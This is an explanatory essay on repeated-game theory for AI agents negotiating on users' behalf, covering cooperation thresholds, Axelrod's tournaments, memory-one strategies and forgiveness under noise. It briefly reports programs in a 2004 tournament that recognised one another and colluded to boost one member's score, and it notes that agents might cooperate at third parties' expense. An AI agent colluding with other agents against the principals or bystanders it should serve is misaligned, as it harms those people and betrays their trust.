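# How an AI agent acting for a user should treat other agents in repeated games

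## Repeated games and the delegated agent

In game theory, a repeated game is one that the same players play again and again, and each can see what the other did before and act on it. The theory was developed for people, firms and states, but it now also applies to AI agents, which are software that chooses and acts for a person or an organisation, because these agents have begun to deal with one another. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, expects personal agents to talk to the agents of their users' bosses and spouses. Many of these pairs will meet more than once, so whoever builds or instructs an agent has to decide how it should treat a partner it will meet again.

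For example, two small firms, a furniture maker and a printer, might share a loading dock. Each has a scheduling agent, and every Friday the two agents file booking requests for the following week. Neither sees the other's request before the deadline. An agent can ask for the hours its firm needs, or it can pad the request to be sure of the best slots. If both ask honestly, the dock runs smoothly. If only one pads, its firm gets the best slots and the other firm's lorries wait. If both pad, each firm holds hours it cannot use and lacks hours it needs. By the next Friday, each agent has learned from the empty slots what the other did, and they file again.

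The furniture maker is its agent's principal, the party the agent acts for. The agent is a delegated agent because it chooses its moves without asking for approval of each one. This is a stronger role than giving advice. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of multi-party negotiation, compares delegates, to which people cede control, with AI advisers and coaches. For the furniture maker, the printer's agent is the counterpart and the printer is the counterpart's principal. Anyone else the bookings affect is a third party, such as another tenant who relies on the leftover hours. Third parties have no agent representing them in the bookings, and the two agents might cooperate very well at their expense.

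### Why defection wins a single round

The dock is a prisoner's dilemma in which honest booking is cooperation and padding is defection. The numbers in each cell measure how well each principal does in a week, with the agent's own principal listed first.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector (the sucker's payoff). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated versions usually also require R to exceed the average of T and S (here, 3 versus 2.5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

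Suppose the two agents will meet only once. If the counterpart cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the counterpart defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better in both cases, and the counterpart can reason the same way, so both agents defect and each principal gets 1 instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would have earned. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own move.

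The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that players who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, can be caught in the dilemma. This includes an agent that is perfectly loyal to its principal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* accordingly treats failures of cooperation as a danger even among agents that are each well aligned.

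### What repetition changes

Researchers studied the prisoner's dilemma as a repeated game from the start. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row. In theory, players who know the number of rounds should defect in all of them. They have no future cooperation to protect in round 100, so both defect. Since they can predict this, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not play this way. Commenting on the experiment, John Nash distinguished games of fixed length from games with a constant chance of stopping after each round, where this reasoning fails because there is no known last round.

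For agents, the important quantity is the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. The expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ).

Now let the counterpart punish forever: it cooperates until the first defection against it and defects in every round afterwards. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. An agent that always cooperates with a Grim player expects

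3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects at once gets 5, and after that it can do no better than mutual defection:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. For general payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Defecting gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, so it is no better than cooperating once the agent expects, on average, at least one later round. Waiting to defect is no better either, because the agent faces the same choice every week.

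Tit for tat is milder than Grim. It opens with cooperation and then copies the counterpart's previous move. Permanent defection earns the same against it as against Grim, so that plan again stops being profitable at δ = 1/2. But a defector can now restore cooperation. It can defect once for a payoff of 5, cooperate in the next round while tit for tat punishes it, and then return to mutual cooperation. This detour gains T − R = 2 now and loses R − S = 3 a round later, if there is a later round. It is unprofitable when 3δ ≥ 2, so forgiveness raises the threshold to (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. Because tit for tat responds only to the last move, the best reply is always to cooperate, always to defect, or to repeat the detour forever. In general, cooperation with tit for tat is stable when δ is at least the larger of this ratio and the one for Grim.

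A standing weekly relationship easily meets both thresholds. If the dock arrangement has a 2% chance of ending each week, δ is 0.98. Steady cooperation then has an expected total payoff of 150, compared with 54 for defecting against a Grim player and about 126 for endlessly alternating against tit for tat.

People often make these choices badly, even when they know the other player's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told subjects that they faced a computer playing Grim, with payoffs that again put the threshold at 1/2. Across three groups, only 1–3% of subjects followed the optimal policy throughout. Between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after they had themselves defected, which could not raise their payoff, and many defected late in a game because they guessed that it was about to end. A fixed rule would avoid both mistakes, which is some argument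 for delegating such choices, although a real agent will seldom know its counterpart's strategy as these subjects did.

### Why someone has to choose a disposition

Meeting the thresholds makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game continues, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

Many other equilibria lie between these extremes. By the folk theorem, if the players care enough about the future, an equilibrium can deliver any pair of average payoffs that their moves could jointly produce, provided each player gets more than it could secure against a hostile counterpart. In the dock game, that secure amount is 1. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the basic proof in a few lines. The players follow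 some pattern of moves, and if one departs from it, the other holds the offender down to its secure amount from then on. For patient players, this loss outweighs any momentary gain from departing.

A threat of this kind may not be credible, since punishing can hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore prove a stronger version for two players, in which punishment lasts a limited number of rounds and a player who fails to carry it out is punished in turn. The threat in tit for tat generally isn't credible, because if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other would do better to overlook it than to retaliate.

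The theorem allows unfair arrangements and gives no reason to prefer an even split. Suppose the printer's agent pads its request one week in four and the furniture maker's agent tolerates it. The printer averages 3.5 and the furniture maker 2.25. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so two patient agents could sustain this arrangement forever if each expected a deviation to lead to permanent mutual defection.

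Experience does not reliably lead players to the good equilibria, either. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated dilemmas each. Cooperation dwindled in games where it could not be an equilibrium, and sometimes stayed low in games where it could. A somewhat better predictor was a stricter test, which asks whether Grim is the best reply to a counterpart that is equally likely to play Grim or to always defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a game passes this test if δ is at least 0.6. In games that passed, cooperation grew with experience on average, but it fell in several sessions.

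So the game alone doesn't determine how an agent should act. Someone has to give it a disposition, a rule for responding to a counterpart's past behaviour that is fixed before the interaction begins. The philosopher Peter Danielson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, treated the dilemma as a problem of designing players that do well against a variety of likely opponents, which is also the task for anyone building a delegated agent. Fixing the rule in advance also affects how people behave. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people behaved more fairly or cooperatively through programmed agents, and suggests that delegation works as a commitment that keeps people from changing course on impulse during the game.

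Four dispositions are the main candidates:

- A reciprocal agent answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.
- A forgiving agent returns to cooperation after a counterpart's defection instead of punishing without end.
- A generous agent accepts at least as large a share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation as the counterpart bears. If the counterpart averages 2.8, the generous agent averages 2.8 or less.
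- An extortionate agent ensures that its own gain above mutual defection is a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the counterpart's gain. With a multiple of three, a counterpart that averages 1.5 leaves the extortioner with 2.5.

The labels can overlap. Tit for tat, for example, is both reciprocal and forgiving, while Grim never forgives. No one should expect a universal winner, since *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) found none among 195 strategies.

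### Writing a disposition as four probabilities

Comparing dispositions requires an exact way to write them down, and the usual one is the memory-one strategy. It takes account of only the last round, which can end in four ways, and sets a probability that the agent cooperates next for each of them. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the agent's own move first, so CD means that the agent cooperated and the counterpart defected.

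| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The opening move needs a separate entry. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a fifth number in front of the other four. (The paper uses w for the chance that the game ends, which is 1 − δ.) The opening move can matter a good deal, since two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round if both open with cooperation but only 1 each if both open with defection.

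With only zeros and ones there are sixteen such strategies. Fractions allow for degrees of forgiveness, so an agent with 0.3 in the CD column cooperates 30% of the time after it cooperated and the counterpart defected. The extortionate strategies of zero-determinant theory are also specific choices of the four numbers. Two memory-one strategies together determine the probability of each outcome in the next round, given the last one. If the agent has just cooperated and the counterpart defected, the agent cooperates again with its CD probability. The counterpart saw the same round from the other side, so it cooperates with its DC probability. The product of the two is the chance of mutual cooperation in the next round. Repeating the calculation for each of the four outcomes gives the probabilities of moving from any outcome to any other, which can be used to calculate the long-run average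 payoffs.

Real agents can log every past dealing, so one round of memory is a simplification. It keeps the mathematics manageable, since a strategy that looks back two rounds already needs sixteen probabilities (*Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, 2024). But Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that optimised strategies with longer memories can outperform memory-one strategies when an agent faces several opponents.

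### Which dealings fit the model

The model suits dealings that recur with no known end, where each side can gain by a small betrayal and the other side will notice. One example is a supplier that could cut quality and a buyer that could pay late. The two sides don't have to act at the same time. In a single sale where one side pays or delivers first, the other is tempted to keep the money or the goods without doing its part, so the first side expects this and holds back. Repeated dealings offer much the same remedy for this problem as they do when both sides act at once.

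The repeated-game model does not fit a one-off sale. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, imagines a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over a used bicycle. The two will probably never meet again, so δ is close to zero and threats of future retaliation have no force. Reputation can sometimes substitute for repeated meetings. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, notes that partners can change as long as players can see enough of each other's past. A marketplace with honest reviews might meet that condition.

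Selling the bicycle also involves bargaining over a price, which has a different structure again. If the seller would accept €100 and the buyer would pay €160, both are better off with any price in between than with no sale, but within that range every euro one side gains is a euro the other loses. No move plainly counts as cooperating, and a low opening offer is not a defection. The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 therefore do not settle how hard the agent should press. According to Loupia, Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

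In a pure coordination game, agents have no reason to cheat, so there is nothing to deter. If two calendar agents are looking for any hour when both their principals are free, treating a missed slot as a defection would only do damage. The stag hunt is similar in that each player does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting on one. An agent in a stag hunt should therefore cooperate if it expects its counterpart to do so. The obstacle is doubt about the counterpart, which reassurance can remove but punishment probably cannot.

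Many commercial agents can also walk away. If the dilemma includes an option not to deal, and that option is worth more than mutual defection but less than mutual cooperation, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either side would rather leave. A buyer's agent that can use other suppliers may therefore need retaliation much less than the furniture maker's agent, which has only one dock.

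## Reciprocity and what the tournaments showed

The four probabilities give a precise definition of reciprocity. A fully reciprocal agent cooperates with probability 1 if its counterpart has just cooperated (after CC or DC) and with probability 0 if its counterpart has just defected (after CD or DD). This strategy is tit for tat. The agent's own last move doesn't affect what it does next.

Unlike tit for tat, an agent that always cooperates does so even after CD and DD, so its counterpart can defect without being punished. Grim differs from tit for tat only after DC, when the agent has just punished a counterpart that cooperated. Tit for tat then cooperates again, while Grim keeps defecting.

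These entries matter a lot. Suppose the dock arrangement lasts ten weeks, and the printer's agent books honestly for two weeks, then pads its request in the third. How the printer's agent should sensibly act from then on depends on the furniture maker's agent.

| Furniture maker's agent | Printer's agent from week 4 | Furniture maker's total | Printer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Keeps padding, since nothing discourages it | 6 | 46 |
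| Plays tit for tat | Returns to honest booking | 29 | 29 |
| Plays Grim | Books honestly once, meets more padding and gives up | 17 | 17 |

Ten weeks of honest booking would have brought each firm 30, so under tit for tat the incident costs each of them one point.

Reciprocity also comes in degrees. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time after the other agent cooperates and 30% of the time after it defects is still reciprocal, but less strictly than tit for tat.

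### Axelrod's two tournaments

Whether reciprocity pays depends on how the counterparts behave, which can't be predicted from theory alone. So in 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that would play it. He reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Fourteen programs entered. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The possible payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and the program with the highest total score won. Two programs that cooperated in every round would each earn 600 points in a match, and two that defected in every round would each earn 200.

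Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and came first with an average of 504 points a match. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. The eight highest-scoring programs were all "nice" in Axelrod's sense, meaning they were never the first to defect, or at least not until the last few rounds. The eighth averaged 472 points and the ninth only 401.

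The order among the nice programs depended largely on two others, which Axelrod called kingmakers. One, by Leslie Downing, estimated how likely its counterpart was to cooperate after each of Downing's possible moves, and chose the move with the best expected long-run payoff. It initially assumed that counterparts were unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat answered every move in kind, so Downing's program soon calculated that cooperating would score better, and both finished with 597 points. Grim, entered by James Friedman, kept defecting even after Downing's program tried to cooperate, and got only 207 points from their match. The difference between those two results accounts for more than four fifths of the gap in overall score between tit for tat and Grim, which came seventh.

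Tit for tat won again in Axelrod's second, larger tournament, which he described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants had all seen an analysis of the first tournament. They no longer knew how long a match would last, because Axelrod announced a 0.346% chance of ending after each move. This put the continuation probability above 0.99, far beyond the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 for stable cooperation. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair.

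Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from these results, and Glynatsi and colleagues restate them. A player should not be envious, meaning it should not try to earn more than its counterpart. It should not be the first to defect. It should reciprocate both defection and cooperation, which makes it provocable and forgiving. It should also not be too clever.

The right amount of forgiveness was already less clear. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted it to the second, where it came 24th. That tournament also included Tester, a program that defected in the first round to see how its counterpart would respond. If the counterpart ever retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise, it soon began defecting every other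 round. Because it never defected twice in a row, tit for two tats never retaliated. Tester came only 46th, but it lowered the scores of the more lenient programs.

### Winning without outscoring anyone

Tit for tat cannot outscore its counterpart in a match. It defects only in the round after its counterpart has defected, so it has always defected either as many times as its counterpart or one time fewer. When only one player defects, that player gains T − S = 5 points on the other, and when both make the same move, the gap stays the same. Tit for tat therefore finishes a match level if its counterpart cooperated in the last round, and exactly 5 points behind if its counterpart defected.

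Tit for tat can still win a tournament, because two players' combined score varies between matches by much more than the 5 points by which it loses to a defector. Suppose four programs enter, two that play tit for tat and two that always defect, and each plays the others for 200 rounds. A tit-for-tat program earns 600 against its twin and 199 against each defector, for a total of 998. A defector earns 204 against each tit-for-tat program and 200 against the other defector, for a total of 608, so the defectors finish last even though they beat tit for tat in every match between them.

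Johann Joss entered Axelrod's first tournament with a version of tit for tat that defected 10% of the time after its counterpart cooperated. According to the scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, it outscored 12 of its 14 opponents in their individual matches and tied with the other two, yet it came twelfth overall with an average of 304 points. It beat tit for tat by 230 to 225, but its defections set off retaliation that ended in permanent mutual defection, when each side could have scored 600 by cooperating throughout.

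Two of the nice programs also beat tit for tat, by defecting in the last two rounds. Each scored 594 points over the first 198 rounds, 5 in the next and 1 in the last. Their total of 600 was the same as they would have scored by cooperating to the end, while tit for tat finished with 595.

These were not isolated cases. Rapoport and colleagues ranked the programs in the first tournament by points and then by matches won, and found no significant correlation between the two rankings (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

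The contrast was especially sharp in 2012, when the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament of 19 strategies to test the newly discovered zero-determinant strategies, which force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. *Overview of strategies*, in the documentation for Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of such programs, lists how the tournament's strategies ranked on both measures. In the table, ZDGTFT-2 is a generous zero-determinant strategy and Extort-2 is an extortionate one.

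| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Rank by score | Rank by wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 16 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 18 |
| Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 8 | 8 |
| Extort-2 | 8/9 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 18 | 2 |

In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), the physicist Freeman Dyson, who discovered the zero-determinant strategies with William Press, called this an "extreme reversal of roles". Dyson assumed that evolution rewards winning matches and concluded that cooperation loses. A user whose agent plays for them has no reason to share that view, because the user receives the points and gets nothing for winning a match. Judged by points, Extort-2 was a bad choice in that tournament, finishing ten places below a program that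 in effect tossed a coin.

Press adds a caution about tit for tat in the same exchange. It guarantees both players the same score, but not a high one.

### The second tournament, 25,000 times over

Axelrod ran his second tournament only once, and some programs moved partly at random, so luck could have affected the result. The final tournament code is lost, but the entrants' programs survive. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) made the original Fortran files run on modern computers with minimal changes and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Axelrod's report gives only four of his five match lengths, so the researchers inferred the fifth from the average.

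Tit for tat again had the highest average score, 2.878 points a round, and it won 63% of the repetitions. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original ranking, averaged 2.861 and won 31%. With different random numbers in 1980, Borufsen's program might well have become the famous one. It mostly plays like tit for tat, but it has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks its counterpart's play, and it starts defecting if the counterpart seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time.

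Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, mostly by one to three places. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Its surviving code contained a bug, which the team corrected, but no one knows whether the bug affected the original result.

The reconstruction also shows that the field was highly cooperative. The programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, and tit for tat in 92%. Only programs in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the first tournament, since many entrants knew that tit for tat had won and designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. Its second victory is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts who failed to beat it had also filled the field with good partners for it.

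To test how much the result depended on who entered, the team added newcomers from 209 other strategies in the Axelrod-Python library. They ran a tournament with every possible set of one to four newcomers, nearly 79 million in all. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. It usually wins as long as the original entries make up most of the field.

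Adding all of Stewart and Plotkin's strategies dropped tit for tat to fourth place. ZDGTFT-2 came first with 2.834 points a round, followed by Borufsen's program with 2.825, generous tit for tat with 2.819 and tit for tat with 2.812. Average cooperation was still 73%, and the other original programs moved only modestly. Zero-determinant strategies did not do well as a class and were scattered through the ranking. The strategies that overtook tit for tat were still reciprocal, but each had some way to let a defection go unpunished or to end a cycle of retaliation.

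The results changed much more when Knight and colleagues put all 272 strategies into one tournament. Average cooperation fell to 63%, and tit for tat was not among the top 16. Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, in 16th place with 2.735 points. The winner, with 2.802, was a lookup table trained with an evolutionary algorithm, and 11 of the top 15 strategies were machine-trained. The other four were elaborate hand-written strategies, including two versions of Gradual, which answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two and so on, and cooperates twice after each punishment to help restore cooperation. The leaders cooperated well with one another but much less with low-ranking programs, which they seem to have exploited.

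The success of the trained strategies partly undercuts Axelrod's warning against cleverness. But as Glynatsi and colleagues point out, the designers had trained these strategies against many of the programs in this library, an advantage that a real agent would lack. The result is better evidence of what an agent can do after practising against the population it will meet than of how it would treat a stranger.

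Noise changed the order again. When Knight and colleagues gave each move in the original field a 1% chance of flipping to its opposite, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time and tit for tat 70%. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but stayed ahead of tit for tat. In the large field, the best of the original entries rose to fifth place with 1% noise and third with 5%. Some of the 1980 programs apparently had safeguards that were of little use in a friendly tournament without errors. The comparison isn't quite fair to the other programs, because their authors might have written them differently if they had expected errors.

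### What winners have in common

One way to depend less on a particular field is to vary it. Glynatsi and colleagues, who found no universal winner among their 195 strategies, ran about 45,600 tournaments. Each time they drew a random set of between 3 and 195 strategies and a random match length of up to 200 rounds. They played each set in four versions: plain, with noise, with a random ending, and with both. They then compared the winners' behaviour with Axelrod's advice and revised it. Knight and colleagues endorse the revised list:

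- Be nice if moves are reliable or matches are long.
- Reciprocate, but retaliate readily in short matches and be generous in noisy ones.
- Be a little envious.
- Feel free to be clever.
- Adapt to the field, and cooperate about as much as its average member.

The evidence for being nice is fairly direct. In plain tournaments, strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher (correlation 0.50), while those that cooperated after mutual defection tended to rank lower (correlation 0.41).

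The evidence on generosity is mixed. In each of the four versions, more cooperation after CD is associated with a worse rank in a regression. The penalty is smallest in noisy tournaments and largest in those with a random ending, which fits the advice. Yet Glynatsi and colleagues found that many winners cooperated about half the time after CD, and they concluded that generosity helps even without noise. Both findings could be true if an intermediate amount of forgiveness is best, since a linear regression cannot detect that. In tournaments with a random ending, and to some extent in plain ones, another group of winners never cooperated after CD.

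The winners described as "a little envious" showed some extortionate behaviour, but much less than the extortionate zero-determinant strategies, which try to exploit everyone and cannot settle into cooperation with a strong opponent. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the successful strategies exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. Ranking strategies by points cannot settle how an agent acting for someone should treat weak opponents.

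The last rule, about adapting to the field, rests on the finding that winners usually cooperated about as often as the average strategy in their tournament. This may help explain tit for tat's early success, because copying a counterpart's last move keeps the two cooperation rates close. The rule is hard to use as an instruction because an agent's cooperation rate depends partly on how its counterparts behave, and an agent at the loading dock cannot observe the average for a whole population. It can instead reciprocate the behavior of the counterpart it has.

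### From tournament rank to advice for an agent

If a program that always cooperates joins the small tournament of two tit-for-tat programs and two defectors, each tit-for-tat program earns another 600 points and each defector another 1,000.

| Field | Tit for tat's total | Always defect's total |
|---|---|---|
| Two of each | 998 | 608 |
| Two of each, plus one that always cooperates | 1,598 | 1,608 |

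Tit for tat falls from joint first to joint third, although its principal is 600 points better off and it has not changed its behaviour towards anyone. The ranking changed because of what happened in other players' matches. Rapoport and colleagues object to Axelrod's method in general for this reason, since a program's success depended on matches it did not play in, particularly those involving the kingmakers.

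Glynatsi and Knight (2020) describe in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* how a Southampton University team entered 60 programs in the 2004 tournament. The programs could recognise one another and colluded to raise the score of one of them. Three of the programs took the top three places. If each program had been acting for a different principal, most principals would have had reason to complain.

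Which program wins also depends on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from Axelrod's first tournament, divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while the two programs that defected in the last two rounds won 30% and 25%. This seriously weakens the claim that tit for tat is the best strategy, but it matters little to a principal, because the programs' scores against nice opponents mostly differed by a few points in 600. In a knockout, differences that small can decide which programs win and which are eliminated.

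Rankings generally exaggerate differences in this way. In the reconstruction by Knight and colleagues, the first-place strategy scored 2.878 points a round and the fifteenth-place strategy scored 2.743. Over a year of weekly bookings at the dock, the difference comes to about 7 points out of 150. A principal might reasonably give up those points for a rule that is easier to understand and check.

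Payoffs also vary between dealings, while nearly all the tournaments used 5, 3, 1 and 0. Rapoport and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people's rate of cooperation ranged from 27% to 77% across seven sets of payoffs. The lowest rate came with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50. With those payoffs, cooperation with tit for tat is stable only if the continuation probability is at least 49/51, or about 0.96. One betrayal can cancel the gains from 50 rounds of cooperation, so an agent that opens by cooperating with a stranger risks much more than Axelrod's entrants did.

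A developer therefore needs to estimate what a disposition will earn its principal from the counterparts it is likely to meet. These may include language models, which Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, have already matched against 240 classical strategies. Suppose for simplicity that a share p of counterparts play tit for tat, the rest always defect, and each relationship lasts n rounds. On average, an agent that plays tit for tat earns

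3n·p + (n − 1)(1 − p),

and an agent that always defects earns

(n + 4)p + n(1 − p).

For relationships of more than two rounds, tit for tat earns more if p is greater than 1/(2n − 3). With 200 rounds, one reciprocating counterpart in 396 is enough. The share must exceed 1 in 17, or about 6%, with ten rounds, and a third with three rounds. Opening with cooperation loses only one point against a defector, so a reciprocal agent can meet many defectors and still earn more if its relationships are long.

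Counterparts that always cooperate make defection more attractive, because a defector earns 5 points a round from them and a tit-for-tat agent earns 3. Over 200 rounds, tit for tat outscores constant defection only if reciprocal counterparts at least slightly outnumber unconditional cooperators. The case for a reciprocal agent therefore depends on other agents being willing to retaliate, and a developer whose agent never retaliates gives others more reason to defect, including against other developers' agents.

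## Forgiveness and generosity when moves go wrong

Retaliation protects a reciprocal agent from deliberate defectors, but the agent also retaliates against accidental defections. Suppose the printer's agent means to book the dock for four hours, but its request times out and the booking system uses an old draft for eight. The furniture maker's lorries wait just as they would if the printer's agent had padded its request on purpose.

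This is a wrong move, or mis-implementation. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) distinguishes it from a misperception, where a player makes the move it intended but the other side misreads it. At the dock, a lost message could cause a misperception. The printer uses all the hours it booked, but the usage report never arrives, so the furniture maker's agent concludes that the hours went unused. An ambiguous reply can also cause one. If the printer's agent writes that it can "probably" leave Thursday free and the furniture maker's agent reads this as a promise, a later booking for Thursday will look like a betrayal.

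A wrong move does real damage, but the agent that made it can often discover the mistake, for instance by comparing the request it meant to send with the confirmation it received. Neither agent has reason to suspect that a move has been misread, though the misreading does no damage until someone reacts to it.

### One error between two tit-for-tat agents

Suppose both dock agents play tit for tat and the printer's request goes wrong in week 2.

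| Week | Furniture maker's agent | Printer's agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

Each agent copies what the other did the week before, so after the single defection they take turns defecting forever. Each principal averages 2.5 a week instead of 3. A misread move starts the same cycle one week later, when the agent that misread it retaliates.

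More errors will follow, and the next one can help or hurt. If it hits the agent that was about to defect, both cooperate and peace returns. If it hits the agent that was about to cooperate, both defect, and they keep defecting until another error puts them back into alternation. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, so each side averages

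¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two agents that chose each move by tossing a coin would earn the same. Rarer errors only delay the decline. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the first error happens after about 50 rounds on average, or roughly a year at the dock.

### Three ways to stop the echo

**Generous tit for tat** cooperates after the counterpart cooperates, as tit for tat does, but it also cooperates with some probability q after the counterpart defects. Au and Nau trace it to a 1985 proposal by Molander to mix tit for tat with unconditional cooperation. The strategy depends only on the counterpart's last move. Because it forgives regardless of who was at fault, it corrects for both wrong moves and misread ones.

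An agent playing **contrite tit for tat** tracks whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. An agent in bad standing accepts punishment without retaliating. This quickly corrects moves made by mistake, but not misread moves, because each agent then believes the other is to blame and they take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. The rule also requires an agent to know when its own move went wrong.

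**Win-stay lose-shift**, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates if both players' last moves matched (CC or DD) and defects if they differed (CD or DC). It corrects both kinds of error through one round of mutual defection.

The table shows the moves after the printer's mistake under each rule, with the furniture maker's move first. Generous tit for tat here forgives one defection in three. The last column compares the pair's combined payoff with the 6 points a week they get from mutual cooperation.

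| Both agents play | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Points the pair loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | CD | DC | CD | 1 a week until the next error |
| Generous tit for tat | CD | DC, or CC one time in three | CC five times in nine, otherwise CD | 3 on average |
| Contrite tit for tat | CD | DC | CC | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CD | DD | CC | 5 |

When two agents play generous tit for tat, each forgiving a defection with probability q, one wrong move lowers their combined score by an expected 1/q points. The loss is 3 points if q is 1/3 and 10 points if q is 1/10. With q = 1/3 and a 1% error rate, the agents average about 2.97 points each per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

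The rules differ more in how easily a counterpart can exploit them. Contrite tit for tat punishes every unprovoked defection, so it is no easier to exploit than tit for tat. Win-stay lose-shift is a poor choice with these payoffs. A counterpart that defects once against it gains T − R = 2 and loses R − P = 2 in the following round of mutual defection, so defecting raises its expected payoff whenever the game might end before that round. Win-stay lose-shift also tries cooperation again after every mutual defection, so a counterpart that always defects alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, while the other principal averages 0.5. Against tit for tat, the same defector would average about 1, and so would tit for tat.

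### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit for tat, which forgives a defection with probability q, can be exploited if q is too high. As with tit for tat, it is enough to check whether the other agent would gain by alternating between defection and cooperation or by always defecting.

Take alternation first. A counterpart that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R at once. In the next round the generous agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the counterpart R − S. In a long relationship the plan doesn't pay if

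(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, which means q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent should forgive at most 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 of defections. This limit keeps a counterpart from profiting by cheating occasionally and relying on forgiveness.

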